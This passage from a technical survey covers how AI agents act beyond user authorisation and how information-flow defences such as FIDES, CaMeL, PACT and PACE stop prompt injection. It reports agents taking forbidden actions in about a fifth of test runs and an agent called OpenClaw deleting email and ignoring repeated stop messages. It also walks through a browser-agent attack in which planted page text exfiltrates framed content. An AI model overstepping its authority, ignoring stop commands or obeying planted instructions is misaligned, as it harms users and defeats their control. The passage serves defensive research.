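The earlier agents often acted even when the search result showed a second reservation. The newest models looked up the second reservation and stopped, but they too went ahead when the search gave no sign of it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing the agent can read distinguishes one match from two, it will act without asking first equally often in both cases. A prompt that makes it hesitate more when there are two reservations will therefore make it hesitate just as much when there is only one.

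What the user says about the facts also affects whether agents act. When users asked to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the record showed one item, the earlier agents that normally acted went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when users didn't say it was empty. They seem to have treated the user's statement as something to check. But when the user said there was only one reservation and the search counted two, the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78%. A harness therefore shouldn't treat a user's confidence as evidence that the request is clear.

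The option to disclose a doubt worked poorly in practice. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing the action, the agents that had held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

To measure the harm, Zhao and colleagues changed tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, so that another customer had the same name and postcode as the user. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A lookup that returned no account until the user gave a matching street address prevented this. Agents then completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name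 and postcode, as long as the user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

### When should the agent ask?

An agent that asked about every assumption would be useless, so it has to judge which ones matter. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this judgement with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and a proposed action. Ten models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

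The models responded most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair, the same calendar change follows either an instruction to move a meeting or a request to look for conflicts and report them. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, the rate at which each model acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. The last two ranges are less reliable because about half of the pairs for those features also changed something else.

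The three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios were less strict about scope. When the user had asked for something narrower, the share of their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. In 8 of those 12 narrower scenarios, most of the students still thought the agent should act. Three students can't represent users in general, but their answers suggest that people don't always treat the wording of a request as a limit on what an agent may do.

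Agreement with such labels can also be a poor test of a model. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it matched the students' answers more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so the features that should matter mostly had little effect on it.

The models were also much less cautious when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the task version never mentioned permission. Still, a model's judgments about when to ask are weak evidence of when it will ask.

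In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed what the user authorised. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. Each task has a contract that sets out the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions go beyond the instruction. In one task, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error but doesn't authorise it to post there. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden action, so it shows what agents do without outside enforcement.

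Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate varied from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%). Runs that completed the task included a forbidden action about as often as runs overall, at 19.1%. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures, so the overall rate isn't an estimate for everyday use. However, it counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses any others.

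Agents mostly exceeded their authority without an attacker involved. In 87 pairs of tasks, they did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures from the user's own settings, a file or a colleague's message, compared with 17.6% under malicious injections. A defense that only looks for attacks would therefore miss many actions the user never authorised.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the simulated user makes asking look particularly effective because it refuses every proposal that goes beyond the instruction, whereas a busy person may approve one without reading it.

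Agents do much better when someone has written down the limits. When Pochampally gave three models explicit rules about when to act and when to ask, they scored between 97.3% and 100% on balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of case equally. The difficulty is deriving such a rule from an instruction like "pay the invoice".

### What the rest of the conversation adds

Earlier messages can make a vague grant of authority more precise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 conversations about email, code, project management and finance. In each, the user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from a named sender, without listing what this excludes. The conversation ends with a request outside that scope. In one version the sender has already made one to ten requests of the permitted kind, and in the other the sender has made none.

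| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than nine in ten permitted requests, so the history didn't simply make them reluctant to act. For an assistant that has paid a dozen tradesmen's invoices, another invoice is routine, while a request to change the mortgage payment stands out. But two of the three models carried out about a quarter of the out-of-scope requests. A new user's assistant also has no history, and may have wide permissions from the first day.

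Context can also make an agent too permissive, as in the email threads where a colleague made an authorised and an unauthorised request together. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had not marked any contact as internal or external, so the agent had to infer each contact's status from the email address. They attribute the failures to agents handling both requests because they arrived in the same thread. An explicit rule that outside messages needed sign-off prevented most of these failures.

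But an explicit rule helps an agent only while it remains in the agent's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. In her account, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It started clearing out old mail and continued while she sent messages telling it to stop, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW".

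Yue had to use the computer the agent was running on to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete them. The cause is less certain than the retellings suggest. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. Losing the original instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent continued after several new messages telling it to stop.

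Whatever the full cause, the ban on deleting existed only as text in the conversation. Conseca policies and Zhu and Wang's certificates are stored outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove them. If a policy or certificate had allowed only reading, the harness would have blocked the first deletion, even if the ban was no longer in the model's context.

### Can a system verify intent?

All these methods rely on a reading of what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody should call such a reading "verified". Before a payment, a system can check whether the amount is under a limit, and the bank statement will later confirm whether it was. The system can also estimate whether the user wanted the payment, for example with a second model. But no later event can confirm that estimate, because nobody can observe what the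 user had in mind. A user who doesn't complain may simply have put up with the result.

Bhatia and Neuman's example is Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It uses cryptography to tie an agent's purchase to limits on the amount, merchant and time. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but the cryptography doesn't enforce those. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but the name misleading.

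They recommend that systems report two separate results, a pass or fail for the rules and an openly uncertain score for intent. The threshold for the intent score should be higher for actions that are harder to undo. They concede that nobody can calibrate this threshold properly, because that would require knowing what users really wanted. Unwanted actions go through if it is too low, and if it is too high, users get so many questions that they start approving them without reading.

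Stopping an agent can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat, then has to send documents to the letting agency. The agency's own agent demands the user's full bank history, a security monitor correctly halts the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have argued with the agency or decided to hand over the documents.

Zhu and Wang avoid part of the objection by defining intent through the content of the request "rather than a user's unobservable mental state". If the user writes "pay £240" and the certificate allows £2,400, the request alone shows that the certificate is wrong. This works for anything the user spelled out, but less well for the vague parts, where competent readers disagree. The three students who labelled DelegationBench chose the same response in only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

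For those parts, the law of agency offers a better answer. Zhao and colleagues quote a standard summary of US law, which holds that an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations is ordinarily not authorised to act on it. The agent therefore has to notice the ambiguity and ask, but doesn't have to discover what the principal really meant. The principal's answer is a new instruction with its own authority. If the user replies "yes, pay the March invoice", the payment is authorised even if the user meant the April one in the original request.

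Almost any sentence can be read in more than one way, so an agent that asked about every ambiguity would never stop asking. Bhatia and Neuman's emphasis on reversibility helps here, because the agent can act on its best guess when the user can easily undo the result and ask only when undoing it would be hard.

But asking won't help with the altered account. If the agent asks whether to send £240 to the account ending 7731, a user who doesn't know the plumber's account number will probably say yes, and the fraudster will receive the payment with the user's explicit approval.

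## How can the origin of data decide whether an action runs?

The harness can record that the account number ending in 7731 came from an email and that the user never typed it, even though neither the harness nor the user can determine whose account it is. This record is the number's provenance, which information-flow control uses to decide whether a tool call may run. It labels every piece of data, carries the labels over as the agent copies and combines data, and blocks any call whose labels break a policy.

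The method is decades older than language models. It treats a program as having sources, where data comes in, and sinks, where data leaves or has an effect. For an assistant, the mailbox, the web and the user's own typing are sources, while bank transfers and outgoing emails are sinks. The check depends on where a text came from rather than whether it looks suspicious, so an email worded well enough that it could get past an injection detector would still count as outside data.

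### Labels and the join rule

An integrity label records whether the system trusts the source of the data, and a confidentiality label records who may receive the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts with two values for each label. Data is either trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**), and either public (**L**, for low confidentiality) or secret (**H**, for high).

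Dorothy Denning gave such labels a mathematical structure in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The labels have an order, written $\sqsubseteq$ and read as "may flow to". Data may move to a place with the same label or a more restrictive one, so $\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{L} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{H}$. "Untrusted" counts as the more restrictive integrity label because a system can safely do less with untrusted data. Any two labels also have a join, written $\sqcup$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If the agent makes $z$ out of $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

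$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

Trusted data combined with untrusted data is untrusted, and public data combined with secret data is secret. For example, if the assistant writes a payment reference using the user's house number and a line from the plumber's email, the whole reference is untrusted.

Labels can also hold sets of people. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data ($R$), and an integrity label everyone who may have written it ($W$). The join then becomes

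$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y, \qquad W_z = W_x \cup W_y.$$

If the user and the plumber may read the invoice, and the user and an accountant may read the bank statement, then only the user may read a summary of both. The plumber and the bank could still both have influenced the summary's content.

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs went into which output. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the safe assumption is that everything the model writes carries the join of the labels on everything it has read. That makes simple tracking almost useless for the invoice, because the assistant has to open the plumber's email, and from then on every call it proposes is untrusted, even a transfer to the user's own savings account. The two best-known systems avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

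### FIDES: hiding the email from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual cycle in which a model proposes one tool call at a time. They call the part that chooses the next step the planner. With the plumber's invoice, the cycle would go like this:

1. The harness labels the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public.
2. The planner asks for the plumber's latest email. The mail tool returns it with a label on each field. The body is untrusted, while a timestamp from the user's own mail server could be trusted.
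3. The harness compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`. The conversation stays trusted.
4. The planner sends that name and a question, such as "What is the total?", to a second model. This quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable, which is untrusted because the email was.
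5. The planner proposes a payment and gives variable names as the amount and the account. The harness fills in the values, and each keeps its own label.
6. Ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for the payment tool, then runs the call or refuses it.

The call and its arguments now have separate labels. The call's label shows whether untrusted text could have influenced the decision to pay, and each argument's label shows whether that value came from a trusted source.

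Some tasks can't work this way because the planner has to read the email before it can choose a tool. FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but this makes the conversation untrusted from then on. Costa and colleagues also describe an intermediate option in which the quarantined model can only answer yes or no, or pick from a fixed list. An untrusted answer with $n$ possible values gives an attacker at most $\log_2 n$ bits of influence, so a policy might allow it where it would block free-form text. They left this feature out of their experiments because few of the test tasks needed it.

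FIDES has two basic policies. Under the first, a consequential action such as a payment or a deletion runs only if the call and all its arguments are trusted:

$$\text{integrity}\Big(\ell_f \sqcup \bigsqcup_i \ell_i\Big) = \mathbf{T},$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the call and $\ell_i$ the label of argument $i$. Under the second, a message may go out only if every recipient is in $R$, the set of people who may read its contents. The second policy doesn't stop planted text from making the agent send messages, but it limits who can learn anything from them.

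Costa and colleagues let an agent send an email if the action satisfies either policy. If the user says "forward the invoice to my accountant", the action fails the second policy because the accountant wasn't on the original email, but it passes the first because the decision came from the user, so the message is sent. If the planner found the same instruction in an email it opened, the action fails both policies and the harness refuses it.

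### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

The quarantined model comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison proposed one model that talks to the user and controls the tools, and another that reads untrusted text and can only fill in placeholders.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a gap in this pattern. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. A planted line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the first model follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*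 (2025), Willison accepts this as a flaw in his design and explains how the DeepMind system, CaMeL, fixes it.

In CaMeL, the first model sees only the user's request. From that alone it writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email("plumber invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", email)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", email)
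send_payment(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The second model answers the two questions and can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and tags each new value with the values it came from. When it reaches the last line, it can trace `account` back to the email. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities carry the right to use a file.

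Each tool has its own rule about the tags. In Willison's example, the agent may always read the latest email but may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

The program can branch, but only in ways the first model foresaw. This suits short office tasks better than operating a computer, where the agent has to respond to whatever appears on screen. Plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 adaptation of CaMeL to computer-use agents, averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

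Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out another difference between the two systems. CaMeL's rules can express requirements that a simple comparison of labels can't, for example that an address must come from one particular trusted source. However, the protection then depends on someone writing every tool's rule correctly.

### The invoice with labels

Under either system, the harness has the same information when the assistant proposes to send £240 to the account ending 7731. The decision to pay is trusted, because it follows from the user's request and the planner hasn't read the email. The amount and the account number are both untrusted. The result depends on which of these labels the policy checks:

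| Policy | What has to be trusted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tracking, with the email in the planner's view | The call | Refused, because the planner has read the email |
| FIDES, first basic policy | The call and every argument | Refused, because both arguments are untrusted |
| FIDES, as configured for AgentDojo | The call only | Runs |
| CaMeL, with a trusted-recipient rule like the one for email | The account | Refused, or put to the user |

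The third row comes from an appendix, where Costa and colleagues specify that their payment policy ignores the labels of the arguments. The user therefore decides whether to make a payment, but the recipient can come from the email.

None of these policies can distinguish the requested payment from the payment to the altered account, because the labels are the same in both cases. An email is labeled untrusted whether it is honest or fraudulent. Each policy therefore stops both payments or allows both, depending on how strict it is.

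The second payment is easier to prevent. CaMeL's program contains a single payment, and text in the email can't add another. A FIDES planner either never receives the request for another £240 or reads the email and loses the ability to make payments. But labels don't help with the 3 a.m. payment. The user wrote the standing instruction, so its label is trusted, and the label doesn't record a date or whether the user is awake.

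#### A trusted record of the account

To allow the genuine payment and block the altered one, the harness needs a source other than this email for the plumber's account details. The user's list of saved payees is the obvious choice, and the harness could use it in two ways.

The plan could pay the saved payee, as in the Conseca policy, and take only the amount from the email. The account is then trusted, so the policy only has to cap the untrusted amount. Alternatively, the assistant could read the account number from the email, and the harness could accept it only if it matches a saved payee. The genuine invoice would pass this check, and if an altered one failed, the user would find out that something is wrong. The second method also works better if the plumber has changed banks, since the first would send the money to the old account.

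Labels that list possible writers offer another route. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, as Costa and colleagues note, so the harness could label the account number with $W = \{\text{plumber}\}$ instead of just "untrusted". This would supply the source of each argument, which the repaired source clause for Siu and colleagues' formula needed. With $D(p)$ again standing for the choices that the prompt hands over, the test for each part $k$ of the action becomes

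$$W_k \subseteq S_{auth,t} \cup \{\, s : (s,k) \in D(p) \,\}.$$

When a user tells an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, the user lets the plumber choose the account. A check on the data's origin therefore allows the payment if the account number came from the plumber's verified email address and blocks it if the number came from a stranger's. Such a check can fail in several ways. For example, it would allow a payment to a fraudster who sent an account number from the plumber's hacked mailbox.

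The record needs its own label, as Girrens and Wang explain with an example. On Monday a user asks an agent to find an invoice and keep its details, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent treats its own notes as trusted, it now trusts the attacker's number too. Their system, SPA, therefore stores each item with its original label. It gives the planner on Tuesday only a description of the item, then retrieves the value and its label when the plan runs.

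For a new plumber, the user could create a record by typing in the account number from a printed quote or by phoning the plumber for it. Otherwise the harness has to refuse the payment or ask the user. When it asks whether to send £240 to the account ending 7731, it can add that the account number came from an email and matches no saved payee, which gives the user a reason to check.

#### Approving a payment or endorsing an email

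*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a user approving a single call and endorsing data, which means relabelling it as trusted. In its example, a harmless email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after asking once instead of ten times.

For the invoice, endorsing the plumber's whole email is convenient but dangerous, because the user would also be endorsing the request for a second £240 further down, and the planner may act on it. Approving the single payment is safer. Endorsing only the account number would also be safe, provided the user has checked it.

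### How much work the agent can still do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 user tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable and continue. With the checks on, none succeeded. The test favoured FIDES, though, because they had marked as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks target, and a real deployment has no list of the fields attackers will target.

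The checks also stopped legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed with o1 when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Simple tracking, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where many tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text as long as no private data leaks. The remaining loss in banking comes mostly from the tasks themselves. Costa and colleagues found that the planner has to see untrusted data before it can choose its next step in 44% of banking tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is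 meant to prevent.

#### CaMeL in 2026

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with newer models, three times per task, with CaMeL's rules on and off. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels but lets the planning model endorse particular values. The planning model must write any endorsement into the plan before outside data comes in. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs never finished, and the last column excludes them.

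| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Still, CaMeL's rules roughly halved the number of completed tasks while stopping only a few more attacks. Writing the plan first had already stopped the rest. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never include.

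The rules are still worth having. Both successful attacks on Randori were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This is essentially the case of the altered account. The plan is correct and has no extra step, so only a check on the origin of the payment details can stop the attack. When Garby and colleagues removed Randori's ability to endorse data, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks (54.2% instead of 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5). They report that in the original CaMeL evaluation, one successful attack was of the same kind, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it is meant to handle.

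Other tests from 2026 found similar trade-offs between security and task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the full AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. Girrens and Wang's SPA also let no attacks through on AgentDojo, but turning on its label checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because it rejected plans that used outside data in consequential actions, such as paying an invoice.

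AgentDojo's original attacks have also become too easy to resist. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of a selection of them worked on a recent model, even without a defense. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defense, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an assistant that only sorts mail, but it may not be for one that can empty a bank account, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

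#### A refused call need not be a failed task

These completion rates count a refused call as a failure, although in practice the harness could ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes label-based systems look worse than they are, since products such as GitHub Copilot already ask before most consequential actions. A harness with labels has to ask only when the labels don't determine whether a call is allowed. On AgentDojo, even basic tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call, so these figures don't measure how well people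 would judge the requests.

Strict labels often block the tasks in which outside text has the most influence, so some of the work they prevent is also risky. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, compares tasks by how much the user leaves open. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the request specified everything.

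Developers no longer have to build such tracking themselves. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, Microsoft, 2026). The labels pass automatically from one tool call to the next, but the developer must still decide which sources to trust and what each tool requires.

### Tracking websites instead of values

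Web browsers have long used a simpler form of separation called the same-origin policy. It prevents a page from one origin, which is roughly a website, from reading or changing a page from another. This holds even when one page displays the other in a frame, so a malicious page that embeds the user's bank website can't read the balance.

A browser agent can undo this protection, because it may read the whole screen as a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), tested seven browsers with built-in agents at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. Their attack works as follows:

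1. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame from a sensitive site.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Planted text on the page tells the agent to include the frame's contents and to enter the summary in a form.
4. The agent does so, and the form submits itself to the attacker.

The attack worked from start to finish on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions, so a successful prompt injection could have had the same result there. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made them safer but less useful. The attack requires the sensitive site to allow other pages to frame it and to have loose cookie settings. It can also run in reverse, with a malicious advertisement in a frame stealing from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin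 policy in the vulnerable browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Google had described a remedy shortly before these tests. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, presents Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to websites related to its task. For each session, Chrome's design keeps two lists:

- **Read-only origins** are sites whose content the model may see.
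- **Read-writable origins** are sites where the agent may also click and type.

Before the planner can use a new site, a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant. This function receives no web content, so a page can't directly influence its decision. Chrome withholds from the agent any content that comes from a site on neither list, even when it appears in a frame inside a permitted page. The agent can therefore take data only from the listed sites and pass it on only to the writable ones.

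The first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks before tuning them. The simpler design may partly explain why Chrome with Gemini still met the preconditions for the attack several weeks later, since the full design would hide an unrelated frame from the model.

Agent Origin Sets are a coarser form of information-flow control. They treat each site as a source or a sink but don't record which site a particular value came from, so data from any readable site may go to any writable one. They don't require labels on individual values or a policy for each tool, which makes them practical on the open web.

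If the user reads email in one tab and banks in another, the agent needs access to both sites for the invoice task, including write access to the bank. The origin sets would stop a planted instruction to send the user's bank balance to an unrelated site. They wouldn't stop the agent from copying the fraudster's account number from the email into the bank's payment form, because a genuine payment also moves data from the email site to the bank. Chrome's other safeguards include a separate model that checks whether each action fits the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a banking site, and the agent is supposed to pause again before it makes a payment.

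## Where does tracking the origin of data fail?

If labels spread too far, the harness refuses calls that outside text never influenced, and if they get lost, it runs calls that outside text did influence. Fixing one problem tends to make the other worse. Even accurate labels aren't enough to decide whether to allow a call, because outside text is sometimes right and the agent should act on it.

### When everything becomes untrusted

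Under the join rule, labels can only become more restrictive, so in a long session almost everything the agent produces ends up with the most restrictive label. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulated systems that varied in size, connections and tools. A system's design strongly affected how much useful work the labels blocked, but good design alone could not prevent the loss, so something has to remove labels deliberately.

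One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes the tradeoff. A single label for a whole session covers every influence, but it makes tracking impractical for an interactive agent. Labeling each stored item separately keeps the agent useful, but an attacker can write text that obscures an item's source, so the item may be labeled as more trustworthy than it is.

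Another remedy is to drop the labels of inputs that did not influence a tool call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs did. With an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. That rate is low if the misses are accidental, but an attacker can keep looking for texts whose influence the estimate misses.

#### Checking each argument separately

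Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that much over-blocking comes from judging a tool call as a whole. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A harness that makes one decision for the whole call must either block a legitimate email or allow the page to determine the recipient too.

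Their system, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles:

- **Target:** where the action is directed, such as a recipient, a web address or an account.
- **Command:** code or a query that the tool will run.
- **Credential:** a password or key.
- **Content:** text that the action carries, such as a summary.
- **Selector:** which object to act on.
- **Control:** a setting that changes how the tool behaves.

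PACT ranks sources from fixed trusted values at the top, through the user and ordinary tool outputs, to external content at the bottom. A value made from several sources gets the lowest of their ranks. If $\tau(v_i)$ is the rank of argument $i$ and $\tau_i^{\min}$ is the lowest rank that its role accepts, the main condition for running the call is

$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min} \quad \text{for every argument } i.$$

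Fan and colleagues first tested the rule with correct labels, on 17 small scenarios that mixed trusted and untrusted data. PACT made every decision correctly. Their version of CaMeL stopped all the attacks but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions, and their version of FIDES allowed two-thirds but missed most of the attacks. Both versions were simplified reimplementations that checked each call as a whole. The real CaMeL can require a trusted recipient and ignore the origin of the body, and the real FIDES also keeps a label for each argument. The test supports checking arguments separately, but it doesn't establish that PACT is better than either system.

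On AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer the roles and origins itself, it stopped every attack on the three strongest models and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL also stopped every attack, and completed 28.9% to 30.9% of ordinary tasks. The security result is weak evidence because there were only 27 attacks, and the same models resisted 24 to 26 of them without any defense.

The automatic labels were also often wrong. On 20 real tools, PACT assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4%. When unsure, it uses the more restrictive label, which protects the user but prevents some useful work. Carrying labels from one call to the next was essential. In a controlled test without that step, PACT's security fell from 100% to 80%, because untrusted values appeared trusted after passing through an intermediate tool.

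This approach helps less with the plumber's invoice than with the emailed summary. Checking each argument separately helps when outside text supplies the content of an action, but an invoice is meant to specify where the money should go. The account number is a target, so PACT would refuse one that came from the email.

#### Adding the user's authority

PACE, a different system with a similar name, combines origin tracking with a check on what the user authorised. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe it, the harness freezes each proposed call just before it runs and applies two tests:

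1. **Path check.** The harness keeps a graph that links each argument to earlier data. If a path leads from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action, the harness looks for a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call.
2. **Authority check.** The harness works out the call's effects and compares them with a permission derived only from the user's request. The permission limits the purpose, the resources, the arguments, the budget and the time.

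Li and colleagues switched these parts on and off for the same set of cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. AgentDyn is a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
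| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

Over-blocking can be severe. On its own, the path check stopped every attack in these two benchmarks, along with nearly all of the work. Turning on both checks allowed most of the work, because the tested version lets the authority check overrule the path check's blocks. But the authority check achieved almost the same results alone, so tracking origins added very little here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a security benefit specific to the full combination.

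Allowing PACE to overrule a block also means that its proof no longer applies. Only a stricter version, which never restores a blocked call, guarantees that it has cut every recorded path from untrusted data to an unsafe action. All the experiments used the permissive version, which can restore blocked calls. That version may lose less utility in practice than the table shows, since the complete system lost less than three percentage points on the full benchmarks.

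For an invoice, the authority check has the same difficulty as a Conseca policy, because the user's sentence doesn't include the plumber's account number.

### When the trace disappears

PACE recognises earlier data by matching text, including text in a few standard encodings. It can't follow a value that the model has paraphrased, translated or broken into pieces, and language models do all of these routinely. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways in which an influence can escape simple tracking:

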